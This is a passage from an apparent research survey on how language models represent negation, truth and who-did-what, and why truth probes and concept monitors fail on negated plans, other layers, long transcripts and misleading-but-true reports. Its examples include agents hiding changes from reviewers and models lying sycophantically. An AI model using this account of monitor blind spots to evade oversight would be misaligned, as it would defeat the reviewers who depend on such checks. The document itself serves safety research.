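Yoon and colleagues found that attention carries the negation mainly from "not" to the words that define the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", and from there to the final token in the middle layers. The direct path from "not" to the final token had almost no effect. They also identified three later changes that together produce a new answer.

When a question is negated, some attention heads that normally retrieve the original answer draw less on "Spain". One head in layer 31 of Gemma 3 12B gave 36% of its attention to words like "Spain" in the original questions and 9% in the negated ones. Other heads draw more on "the capital of", which raises the scores of cities in general. Some MLP neurons also promote particular cities. The model may say "Paris" when asked for something that is not the capital of Spain, and it tends to favour the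 same few cities whichever capital it must avoid.

To test these parts causally, the researchers reset five heads and 256 neurons to their values from the original question. This moved the model's preference 35% of the way back to the original answer, compared with 2% for randomly chosen heads and neurons. This is clear evidence that these parts matter, but most of the effect remains unexplained.

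They also doubled the change that negation causes in the 256 neurons. If the neurons mainly promoted an alternative, "Paris" should have become more likely. Instead, its probability fell somewhat, and that of "Madrid" fell far more. Even the neurons that supposedly promote a new answer seem to work largely by suppressing the old one.

The same mechanisms were active when the model failed, but more weakly. In the failures, the head in layer 31 still gave 17% of its attention to words like "Spain". Models also repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it, and when it was the answer they most often used as a substitute. For example, a model that often substitutes "Paris" is more likely to answer "Paris" when asked "What is not the capital of France?"

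Zhou and colleagues attribute failures to separate shortcut heads that override a working negation mechanism, while Yoon and colleagues think the mechanism is too weak. Either cause would produce the same wrong answers. Yoon and colleagues found no sign, in any of four models, that their retrieval heads supported the original answer more strongly in failures. This is some evidence against the shortcut explanation for their questions, although they tested different heads from the ones Zhou and colleagues disabled.

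### Do the tasks explain the disagreement?

The two groups asked for different things. "Not a gas" leaves solids and liquids, and "not near the ocean" has its own word, "inland", so a model can usefully build a concept for each. But "not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city in the world, and there is no concept for that collection beyond "city". A model can sensibly answer by keeping the category, suppressing "Madrid" and picking a likely alternative.

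A third task requires the model to construct even less. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5 7B prompts with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. The model still used the word in 5% of samples when it was already unlikely, but in 44% when its probability without the instruction was at least 80%. Among these likely words, the instruction cut the word's average probability at the last layer from 0.93 to 0.22 when the model obeyed, but only from 0.94 to 0.86 when it didn't. The two groups diverged in the last six of the model's 28 layers. Rana concludes that in most failures the suppression never takes hold, which agrees with Yoon and colleagues' findings.

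The task probably explains a good part of the disagreement, but the studies also differ in other ways. Zhou and colleagues studied base models and looked for meaningful words in the output of attention, while Yoon and colleagues studied models further trained as assistants and looked for the parts that change the answer. Both studies include Llama 3.1 8B, though in different versions, and it is also the model in which subtracting the negation direction had no effect at the reported layer. To settle this, someone would have to run both sets of questions through one model and analyse them with the same tools.

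"Without approval" is closer to "not near the ocean" than to "not the capital of Spain", because English has single words for it, such as "unapproved" and "unauthorised". Construction is therefore a reasonable guess for how a model represents the negation in the plans in question. It is a less reasonable guess for "approved by someone other than the security lead", which has no single-word equivalent.

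### Is "What is not the capital of Spain?" a fair test?

Hardly anyone asks such a question sincerely. A person who heard it might assume a slip of the tongue and answer "Madrid", and an assistant trained to be helpful might do the same. Yoon and colleagues had a language model check their questions for grammar and clarity, but they told it to ignore whether a question was natural or plausible in conversation.

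Results on better-defined tasks suggest that this matters. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tested whether models can work out the results of small logic programs under each of four stated definitions of negation. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 100% under all four, although Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer in 40% of cases on the odd questions. A model that can do this clearly has some working representation of "not".

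However, a charitable reading can't easily explain why models repeated their original answer more often when it was also their favourite substitute. Someone who takes the question for a slip would do so for France as much as for Spain. Models also fail on negation outside trick questions. They did badly on the fairly natural prompts of Zhou and colleagues, perhaps partly because they were base models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models were no better at noticing negation, or even worse, until developers trained them to follow instructions. It also cites an audit of ethical decisions in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation.

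The repetition rates show that a negation often fails to control what the model says, but they are a poor measure of whether the model represents the negation at all.

### Comparing two polarities

Obeying a rule is a matter of comparison, because what counts is whether the plan agrees with what the rule demands. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, studied a simple version of this. They gave a model one or three statements and a claim, and asked whether the claim must be true, must be false or is undetermined. For example:

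- Statement: "Jack did not visit PlaceA."
- Claim: "Jack visited PlaceA."

Their hypothesis is that the model looks for a statement about the same event and then compares polarities. Let p be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one, and let m be 1 if the statement and the claim describe the same event and 0 otherwise. Then

result = m · p_statement · p_claim

Here the result is 1 · (−1) · (+1) = −1, so the claim is false. A result of +1 means true, and 0 means undetermined. The product of the polarities has the same role as the product that separated obeying plans from circumventing plans in the exclusive-or example.

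Qwen3-8B was 99% accurate when given three statements. Adding or removing a "not" in the relevant statement shifted its preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as doing so in an irrelevant one. The model had therefore linked each "not" to the right event, and a bag of concepts can't represent that link. But only three of the seven models did well on all the tests. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B answered "true" to nearly everything.

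Doan and colleagues then looked for these quantities inside Qwen3-8B and the smaller Phi-4 Mini. They trained a method to find a small part of the activation, 64 dimensions, that they could swap between two runs. If swapping it changes the answer as the formula predicts, that part carries the quantity in question. They included controls to rule out other explanations and reported the success rate on the hardest one. These are the best results for Qwen3-8B:

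| Quantity | At the last token of the claim | At the token before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity of the claim | 88% | 13% |
| Polarity of the statement | 70% | 15% |
| Whether the two polarities agree | 99.9% | 99% |

The model seems to keep each polarity near the words it belongs to and to pass on mainly the result of comparing them. The researchers trained the part that carried agreement only on "did not", but it also worked for "failed to", which contains no negation word. They caution that when the events match, the polarities agree exactly when the answer is true, so the swapped part may simply hold the answer. It also didn't transfer reliably from cases where the events didn't match.

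A monitor's findings therefore depend on which token it reads. At the token before the answer, it might find a verdict but no longer the two polarities it was based on. Even the verdict may be absent unless something in the prompt makes the model compare its plan with the rule, as the question did here.

### What a monitor would see in "without approval"

None of these studies ran a monitor on a plan, so the following is an inference from their results. Suppose a model has just written "deploy without approval" in its reasoning, and a monitor lists the active concepts at different places:

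| Where the monitor reads | What the activation probably holds | What the list might show |
|---|---|---|
| At "approval", early layers | The concept and a separate negation signal | "approval", perhaps "not" |
| At the last token, middle layers | A general negation signal, perhaps also a constructed concept | Perhaps "unauthorised" |
| At the last token, late layers | The next word or action | "deploy", "now" |

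A monitor that tests only for "approval" would respond at the first of these places, much as it would for "with approval". Adding a negation detector would help only partly, because "deploy without approval" and "get approval but do not deploy" would both give the list "deploy, approval, negation", although only the first breaks the rule. A monitor could do better by checking whether "approval" and the negation signal are strong at the same token, but then its output would no longer be a bag of concepts. If the model forms the concept "unauthorised", a simple list would be enough, provided the monitor reads the right layer and has that concept in its vocabulary.

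Zhou and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues studied only explicit negation words in short prompts, not plans. The last token of a plan keeps changing as the model writes, so a negation signal there may be brief. An agent may also write "skip the review", which contains no negation word. And "do not deploy without approval" contains two negations and obeys the rule, but a detector that looks for a negation signal at "approval" would probably flag it. The nearest evidence on double negation comes from Doan and colleagues, whose better models correctly judged that a negated claim followed from a negated statement. However, the two negations were in separate sentences, and the prompt asked for the comparison.

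## Do truth probes still work when a sentence is negated?

A truth probe is a classifier that reads a model's activations on a statement and scores whether the statement is true. Researchers hope to use these probes as lie detectors, since a model may be lying if it writes a sentence that its own activations represent as false. Negation has been studied more in truth probes than in other monitors, because it is easy to write thousands of statements with known truth values and then insert "not". For example, "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false, so a probe that responds only to how well "Paris" and "France" fit together will misclassify one of them.

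### A failure and a repair

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's probe design, a small neural network, on the activations of LLaMA 30B. They trained the probes on affirmative statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and tested them on a subject absent from the training data. Then they negated some of the test statements. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would be about 50% accurate.

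| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Last layer (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| Negated scientific facts | 37% | 37% | 41% |
| Facts about companies | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| Negated facts about companies | 43% | 46% | 56% |

These probes handled negation only partially. A probe that ignored "not" entirely would classify "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" the same way as "The earth orbits the sun", so it would be right about a negated fact only when it was wrong about the affirmative one. For the scientific facts, that is less than 20% of the time. The probes' accuracy on negated facts was low, but higher than that.

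When Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative versions of the test facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated scientific facts rose only slightly, to 53–60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned something that correlates with truth in the training sentences but isn't truth.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggested that truth probes may pick up close association, as between "Beijing" and "China". In affirmative statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. In the negated versions the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is still the country to which the model assigns the highest probability after "The city of Paris is not in".

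To address this, they trained probes on statements together with their opposites, so that association goes with truth in half of the examples and with falsehood in the other half. These probes did better on other datasets, mainly because they could handle negated translations such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'". Pairing "x is larger than y" with "x is smaller than y" also helped, although neither statement contains a negation.

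Making a probe more accurate did not always increase its direction's effect on the model's output. Marks and Tegmark shifted activations in LLaMA-2-13B along each probe's direction to make the model label false translations as true. On their scale, 100% means that the model labels false statements as true with the same confidence as true ones. For a probe based on average activations, adding negated statements about cities to the training data raised the effect from 77% to 85%. Adding "smaller than" statements lowered it from 71% to 26%, even though the probe classified the same translations more accurately.

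*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) then explained the failure geometrically. In several models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, they found that true and false statements separate along two directions. One direction tracks truth whether or not the sentence contains a negation, and the other reverses when it does. Their probe learns both directions from simple statements. They report that it was 95% accurate on scenarios in which the model itself produced lies, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression.

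### Why a probe can invert

The two directions are enough to derive the failure. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out noise, the activation at the end of the statement is

h = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average activation, t_G is the general truth direction and t_P is the polarity-dependent one. For simplicity, suppose that t_G and t_P are at right angles.

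The product τ·p gives the truth value of the sentence with any "not" removed, which can be called the base truth. It is +1 for both "Paris is in France" (true and affirmative) and "Paris is not in France" (false and negated). A probe that reads only t_P can therefore detect that Paris is in France, but not whether the sentence affirms or denies it.

Now train a probe on affirmative statements by taking the average activation of the true ones minus that of the false ones. Here p is always +1, so the difference is 2(t_G + t_P), and the probe's weights can be written as w = t_G + t_P. Applied to any statement, it gives

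score = w·(h − μ) = τ(|t_G|² + p·|t_P|²)

For affirmative statements, the bracket is always positive and the probe is right. For negated statements, the score is

τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The probe therefore works on negated statements if t_G is longer than t_P, and performs at chance if the two are equally long. If t_P is longer, it labels true negated statements false and false ones true.

Take t_G = (2, 0) and t_P = (0, 3), so that w = (2, 3):

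| Statement | τ | p | h − μ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (2, 3) | 13 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | (−2, −3) | −13 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | (2, −3) | −5 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−2, 3) | 5 |

The AUROC is 1 on the affirmative statements and 0 on the negated ones. If t_P were (0, 1), the same method would give the two negated statements scores of 3 and −3, and the probe would classify both correctly.

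The formula also shows why Marks and Tegmark's repair works. If half of the training statements are negated, the t_P terms cancel in the averages and the probe's weights are just t_G. Every true statement in the table then scores 4 and every false one −4. But a few negated examples may not be enough. If a is the share of training statements that are affirmative, the weights are t_G + (2a − 1)·t_P. In this example, the probe handles negation only if more than 28% of the training statements are negated. Levinstein and Herrmann's 550 negated statements about companies were roughly 3% of their training data. Their probe was a neural network, which does more than compare averages, so this only partly explains why the extra examples helped so little.

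Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, provides real numbers to compare with the derivation. He measured the truth direction in affirmative sentences, t_G + t_P, and the one in negated sentences, t_G − t_P, in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. According to the formula, the cosine similarity between them should be

(|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²)

Vicidomini found −0.415, which would make |t_P|² about 2.4 times as large as |t_G|². An affirmative probe should then invert on negated statements, and it did. Its AUROC was 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction t_G reached 0.954 on the negated ones. If the scores had bell-shaped noise of the same size for both kinds of sentence, the formula would predict a milder inversion, with an AUROC of about 0.19 on negated statements.

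He also looked for the largest differences between true and false statements in a mix of affirmative and negated sentences, without labelling which were negated. The direction this method found had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. In this model, the most prominent difference between true and false sentences is the one that misleads a monitor when sentences are negated.

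### The layer decides which direction is stronger

The lengths of t_G and t_P change as a sentence passes through the model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate linear probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using only affirmative sentences like "The city of Paris is in France." The probes were almost perfect on affirmative sentences from layer 4 onwards, but those from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions. Probes from the middle layers classified negated sentences well.

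To explain the change, Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance in the activations each direction accounts for. If true and false statements are equally common, the variance along a direction in the derivation is its squared length, so these shares can stand in for |t_G|² and |t_P|²:

| Layer | Share of t_G | Share of t_P | Prediction for negated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
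| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 | Inverted, since 0.10 − 0.38 is negative |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | Close to guessing |
| 16 | Larger than t_P | Falling | Correct |

The prediction fits the inversion at layer 7 and the later recovery, though this is a rough check because the probes used logistic regression rather than a difference of averages. Marks and Tegmark saw the same progression when they plotted activations in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, true and false sentences separated in opposite directions depending on whether the sentences were affirmative or negated. The two directions were then at right angles in later layers, and finally the same.

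The early layers already encode whether a sentence would be true without the "not". Poulis and colleagues describe the early probes as capturing mainly surface features such as polarity, but a probe that detected only whether a sentence contains "not" would give true and false negated sentences the same score, and its AUROC would be 0.5. An AUROC near 0 requires information about which country the city is in. The model seems to combine that information with the "not" later, which agrees with the evidence from Zhou and colleagues that the 8B Llama combines negations around layer 14.

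Layer 12 is also the layer that Bürger and colleagues analysed, so Poulis and colleagues regard the two-direction picture as one stage of a transition. The derivation holds for any pair of lengths, whether or not they are right. But a probe's success at one layer is weak evidence of how well probes work at earlier layers.

Probes that read later layers can also fail on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes read layers 52, 56 and 60 of LLaMA 30B, which has 60 layers. The probes trained only on affirmative statements did worse than chance in five of the six tests on negated ones. This older model may have combined negation with facts less well. Their probes also read the last word of each statement, whereas Poulis and colleagues read the full stop after it. Levinstein and Herrmann say this choice made little difference in early tests, but Marks and Tegmark found that activations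 at the last word sometimes clustered by the word itself, for example by "China", whether the statement was true or not.

The text around a sentence also affects truth probes. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a sentence and "Answer:" after it, then trained new probes. For single facts and their negations, the new probes' directions were almost at right angles to the old ones in many layers, and the old probes did much worse on the new activations at some layers. The meaningless prefix "Green table running bright." also changed the directions, though less. A probe tested on bare sentences may therefore behave differently when those sentences appear in an agent's instructions.

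### Is the model or the probe to blame?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's diagnosis and argue that a probe fails on negation mainly because the model itself doesn't represent truth consistently. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, such as animals, cities and inventors, and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. The kind of probe made almost no difference in all but the weakest models.

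This is good evidence that more capable models are easier to probe across negation, but weaker evidence about why probes fail on the smaller ones. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe barely better than guessing would pass. They also tested each model at a single layer, the one where true and false statements separated most clearly overall. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B that was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. Success on four of six topics is about what one would expect at that layer, and the result might have been much better a few layers later.

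Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found a consistent truth direction even in Llama-2-7B. For each city, they wrote an affirmative and a negated sentence with the right country, and the same pair with a wrong one. They searched for directions along which the four activations differ strongly but cancel out when added. At layer 16, the top direction separated true sentences from false ones in both polarities. The next one separated them by base truth, which is what t_P tracks in the derivation, and another separated affirmative sentences from negated ones. The method always returns directions at right angles to each other, so the right angles between these three aren't evidence about the model.

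So, at least for cities, Llama-2-7B contains a truth direction that still works on negated sentences. Bao and colleagues' probes could have missed it because they read an earlier layer, because their training data had no negated sentences, or both. Their explanation fits better if "the model" means the activations at one layer, where t_P can outweigh t_G. The distinction matters because a developer can choose another layer or add negated examples without waiting for a more capable model.

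If a probe's weights overlap with the separate direction for polarity, the scores of all negated statements shift up or down by the same amount. The shift doesn't change their ranking, so the AUROC among negated statements stays the same, but it can push nearly all of them to one side of a fixed threshold. A developer who sets the alarm threshold on affirmative sentences could then get many false alarms on negated ones, or no alarms at all, even from a probe with an excellent AUROC.

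### Other contrasts that a probe can miss

Negation is one of several things that can stop a feature from matching the label. Schouten and Bloem found another in a dataset about everyday causes and effects, where truth probes had done little better than guessing. The strongest direction tracked whether the described outcome was pleasant, because right and wrong answers often differed in pleasantness. The second direction predicted truth with 70% accuracy.

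Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a wider range. They trained probes on five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) in Llama-3.3-70B, and a probe trained on any one of them worked well on the others. But the probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying:

- **Sycophantic lying:** the model drops its original answer to a science question and adopts the one that a user with claimed expertise prefers.
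- **Expectation-inverted lying:** the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement violates the user's expectation and counts as the lie.

The expectation-inverted case resembles negation because an instruction elsewhere in the text reverses how a statement's factual truth relates to its label. A probe that Ying and colleagues trained on this case had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it was partly inverted. Playing a role on request may not be lying, but the problem for a monitor is the same as with "not", since the probe tracks a feature whose meaning has changed.

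A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, as one would expect if mixed training cancels directions that help on one kind but mislead on another. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) offers related evidence. Poulis and colleagues report that its probes transferred better to new tasks after training on more than 40 varied datasets. Developers still have to think of the relevant contrasts in advance.

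Ying and colleagues predicted how well a probe would transfer by comparing its direction with that of a probe trained on the target data, giving more weight to directions in which the target activations vary a lot. This weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for plain cosine similarity. The method helps explain failures but is of little use for anticipating them, because it requires labelled examples of the new kind of lie.

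They also found that the general truth direction may have little effect on what the model says. Shifting activations along a direction specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while shifting them along the general direction made it slightly worse. A probe can read information that the model doesn't use, so a monitor based on the general direction could still work. But if the model could change its behaviour without changing that direction, there would be less reason to trust the monitor in new situations.

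### Harmful and safe statements

Monitors usually look for harm or deception rather than factual errors. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) brings the test closer to that use by pairing harmful statements with safe ones. Some pairs differ only by a "not", such as a claim that a group of people is inferior and the denial of that claim. Others use different wording, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields".

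They used contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without truth labels. It adds "Yes" and "No" to each statement and looks for a direction in which the two versions get opposite, confident scores. Sadiekh and colleagues then checked whether a model's scores for the safe and harmful statements contradict each other. If s is the score for the safe statement with "Yes", u is the score for the harmful one with "Yes", and the "No" scores are 1 − s and 1 − u, their contradiction index is

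CI = s·u + (1 − s)(1 − u)

With s = 0.92 and u = 0.14, the contradiction index is 0.20, so the probe treats the statements as opposites. With s = 0.85 and u = 0.88, it is 0.77, because the probe accepts both. A second measure, polar consistency, checks whether a probe that accepts the safe statement also rejects the harmful one. It is near zero both for a perfectly consistent probe and for one that scores everything 0.5, so it has to be read alongside the contradiction index, which is 0.5 for the undecided probe.

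Among 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters, larger models separated harmful from safe statements more accurately, and instruction-tuned models were more stable when statements switched between affirmative and negated forms. The researchers also replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This worsened the scores of models that had separated the statements well, so the probes were responding to "not" itself rather than just to an extra token.

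The "ttt" control leaves open a simpler explanation, that the probe detects negation rather than harm. When the safe statement is the harmful one plus "not", detecting negation is enough to separate the two. A probe that did this would pass the control, because "ttt" isn't a negation. Ruling this out would take an equal number of pairs in which "not" makes a safe statement harmful, for the same reason that a truth probe needs both polarities.

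### From facts to plans

"Deploy without the reviewer's approval" is neither true nor false, so a truth probe has no obvious verdict to give on it. The derivation can still apply to plans if obeying the rule takes the place of truth. Let v be +1 for a plan that obeys and −1 for one that circumvents. In the earlier example with "show" and "hide", v·p is +1 whenever the plan mentions showing and −1 whenever it mentions hiding. A monitor trained only on affirmative plans would learn the sum of a verdict direction t_V and a content direction t_C, and its score on a negated plan would be

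v(|t_V|² − |t_C|²)

If content is stronger than the verdict at the chosen layer, the monitor flags "do not hide the change from the reviewer" and passes "do not show the reviewer the change". Developers could use the same four wordings to measure which is stronger and pick a layer where the verdict is, or train on all four. But a linear probe can detect a verdict only if the model has computed one. The verdict on a plan depends on a rule that may appear thousands of tokens earlier in the prompt, whereas the truth of a sentence about Paris depends on a fact learned in training.

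Plans also tend to involve more steps than single facts, and truth probes perform poorly on multi-step statements. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57 on these statements, while a probe trained on longer lists reached 0.82. Performance fell as soon as the list had three cities. A rule that two of three reviewers must approve a change requires the same kind of counting. The four models in these experiments had at most 9 billion parameters, and larger models may do better.

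Even a probe that handled all of this would miss an agent that misleads without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models can reliably mislead this way. For example, an agent could send a change to the reviewer, deploy it before getting an answer, and report, "The reviewer has the change, and it is now live." This suggests that the reviewer approved the change, but both halves are true, and a truth probe should score them as true.

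## How do language models represent who does what to whom?

Swapping the roles of two participants can make a plan dangerous without adding a "not". A model has to keep track of who did what to tell "the reviewer approved the agent's request" from "the agent approved the reviewer's request". Researchers have mostly studied an easier version, in which a model links people to attributes. A prompt might read "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome. Where does Alice live?" Nothing the model learned in training connects this Alice to Paris, so its activations must somehow record the link.

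### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models keep this record with shared tags, which they call binding IDs. The mechanism has three steps:

1. The model assigns tag 0 to the first pair (Alice and Paris) and tag 1 to the second (Bob and Rome).
2. It adds each tag to the activations of both members of the pair.
3. When a question mentions Alice, the model finds the tag at "Alice" and retrieves the attribute with the matching tag.

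For pair number k, the activations are therefore

at the entity: h = f_E(entity) + b_E(k)

at the attribute: h = f_A(attribute) + b_A(k)

where f_E and f_A represent the content and b_E and b_A represent the tag. The two versions of a tag are different vectors, but the model treats them as a match.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA 30B with prompts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. If the mechanism is right, the activation at "France" should contain only the country and its tag. When they replaced that activation with the activation of the first country from another prompt, the model answered as if Alice lived in the other country, while its answer about Bob stayed the same. They call this property factorizability.

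If the model uses this mechanism, a token's location in the text also shouldn't matter once the token has its tag. To test this, the researchers edited the model's position information so that the two names gradually traded places. The answers barely changed, whereas they would have reversed if the model matched names to countries by location.

Finally, they swapped only the tags. They estimated the difference between tag 1 and tag 0 by averaging over 500 samples, added it to the activations of the first pair and subtracted it from those of the second. These are the shares of answers that still agreed with the text:

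| Tags swapped on | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 100% |
| The countries | 0% | 3% |
| The people | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping the tags on both sides makes them match again, so the last row looks like the first. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

The tags also work across tasks. In prompts with three people and three countries, accuracy was 88% with tags estimated from the same task, 80% with tags from a task about fruits, 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes and 47% with tags from a task about biographies. Guessing would give 33%. Since the same tag can link a person to a country or a shape to a colour, it evidently carries little information about what the link means.

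Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in all sufficiently large models from the two families they tested, Pythia and LLaMA, but found a different mechanism in one question-answering task.

### What makes the tags emerge

Correct answers alone don't show that a model uses tags. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to find out when tags appear. One task used sequences of arbitrary tokens with the same structure as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct continuation is "tall".

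They averaged the activation at the final token over many prompts that ended with the first entity, which gave a vector ID₀, and did the same for the second entity to get ID₁. On a new prompt about the first entity, they then changed the activation h to

h′ = h − ID₀ + ID₁

A network that uses tags should now give the other entity's attribute. The networks did so in 100% of cases, even though the test entities weren't used to compute the averages. A plain network without attention also reached 100%, so this kind of binding doesn't depend on the transformer's design.

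It depends on varied training data. The intervention flipped nearly all answers with larger vocabularies, but only 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens. The rate also fell to 44% when each token was used only as an entity or only as an attribute in training and the researchers swapped those roles in the test.

A second task, continuing abstract patterns such as ABA and ABB, shows that good performance can be misleading. Networks with a 100-token vocabulary learned to answer correctly, but a similar intervention flipped only 5% of their answers. Training on ten patterns instead of two raised the share flipped to 95%. When every token had a fixed role in training, networks with this vocabulary did well on ordinary tests but failed when the roles were reversed.

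Similarly, if reviewers do the approving in nearly all of a model's training text, the model might identify the approver from the words alone. Large language models are trained on much more varied text than these networks were, so this is probably a bigger risk for unusual events, such as an agent approving a reviewer's request, than for common ones.

### Position, content and direct pointers

A tag that means "first pair" or "second pair" works well for two pairs. But long lists need many tags, and Feng and Steinhardt found that a model confuses tags that lie close together in activation space. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied lists of up to 20 groups in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found three ways that models look up an answer.

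To separate them, the researchers used activation patching with two prompts, each of which lists what four people love and then asks about one of them:

- **Original:** Ann and ale, Joe and jam, Pete and pie, Tim and tea. The question is about Tim.
- **Source of the patch:** Joe and ale, Ann and pie, Pete and jam, Tim and tea. The question is about Ann.

They copied the activation at the last token of the source into the original. The new answer depends on what that activation contains:

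| What the activation contains | Answer in the original list |
|---|---|
| The position of the pair (second) | Jam |
| The content of the question (Ann) | Ale |
| A direct pointer to the answer (pie) | Pie |

All three answers occurred. In the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, position almost fully determined the answer for pairs at the start and end of a 20-item list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the remaining answers were close to the right position but not at it. Content and pointers are more precise, so they help most in the middle of the list.

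Direct pointers are necessary because attention only goes backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "Tim" can't contain "tea", which comes later. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model has to find "tea" first and then follow a pointer to "Tim". Questions about who did something will often require this, because English usually names the doer first.

The three mechanisms together explain the model's behaviour well. A formula that adds up their contributions reproduced Gemma's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula using only position scored 0.44, worse than assigning every answer the same probability, which scored 0.50.

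This is consistent with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that location is irrelevant, because "position" here means the order of the pairs, which their tags also record, and they moved tokens only after the model had assigned the tags. But it does limit where their simple account applies. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added 10,000 tokens of filler text, the content mechanism weakened and position became very vague for most of the first half of the list. An AI agent's transcript can be that long, so a monitor that looks for one kind of tag might work in a short test and fail in use.

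### Who knows what

Deception involves a difference between what two parties believe. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how models keep such beliefs separate. In one of their stories, two characters each fill an opaque container with a different drink, and neither sees what the other does. The model must then say what one character believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character can't know.

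The researchers traced the answer through Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers:

| Layers | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20–34 | The characters and containers have tags that show which came first |
| 33–38 | Each drink has its own tag and copies of its character's and container's tags |
| 34–52 | The last token of the prompt has the tag of the correct drink |
| 52–56 | Attention uses this tag to fetch the drink itself |

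The evidence for the third row is especially convincing. The researchers took a story whose correct answer was "coffee" and replaced the activation at the last token with one from a second story, which had the characters in the opposite order and "tea" as its answer. Between layers 34 and 52, this made the model answer "beer", the other drink in the first story. The activation therefore contained a pointer to the first drink, since the model would have said "tea" if it had contained the answer itself. After layer 56, the same replacement produced "tea".

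A concept-level monitor that reads the last token at layer 40 might therefore find no sign of "coffee", although the model has already determined which drink is correct. At that point, the model represents the answer as a reference to another token rather than as a concept.

Some stories also state that one character can see the other, as in "Bob can observe Carla's actions". This relation has a direction, since Carla may not see Bob. The model appears to tag the sentence and later use the tag to add Carla's knowledge to Bob's. Because the stories had only two characters, the researchers couldn't determine exactly what the model retrieves. Each test used just 80 stories, all of which the model had answered correctly, so the results show how belief tracking works when it succeeds.

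An agent that wants to hide a change from a reviewer has to represent that the reviewer doesn't know about it. If the mechanism is similar in this case, the parts of this belief will be spread across several tokens, and "reviewer", "change" and "know" will look much the same whether or not the reviewer knows.

### Agents and patients

Agents and patients can often trade places, unlike people and countries, since "France lives in Alice" makes no sense. Zhang and McCoy, who fitted a tensor product code to sentences like "the actor will see the chef", also trained linear probes to identify the subject, verb and object. They used three models that turn a sentence into a single vector, called a sentence embedding, mostly for use in search. In new sentences, the probes identified the subject correctly 99–100% of the time and the object 96–100% of the time, each from 77 occupations. They always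 identified the verb correctly, but from only five options. Probes this accurate will nearly always distinguish "the actor will see the chef" from "the chef will see the actor", because they identify a different subject in each.

Zhang and McCoy also derived probes from the fitted code, without training them on labelled sentences. The probes were 90–100% accurate. They use the same vector for "actor" in both roles, so their accuracy suggests that the models reuse one representation of the actor and combine it with a role.

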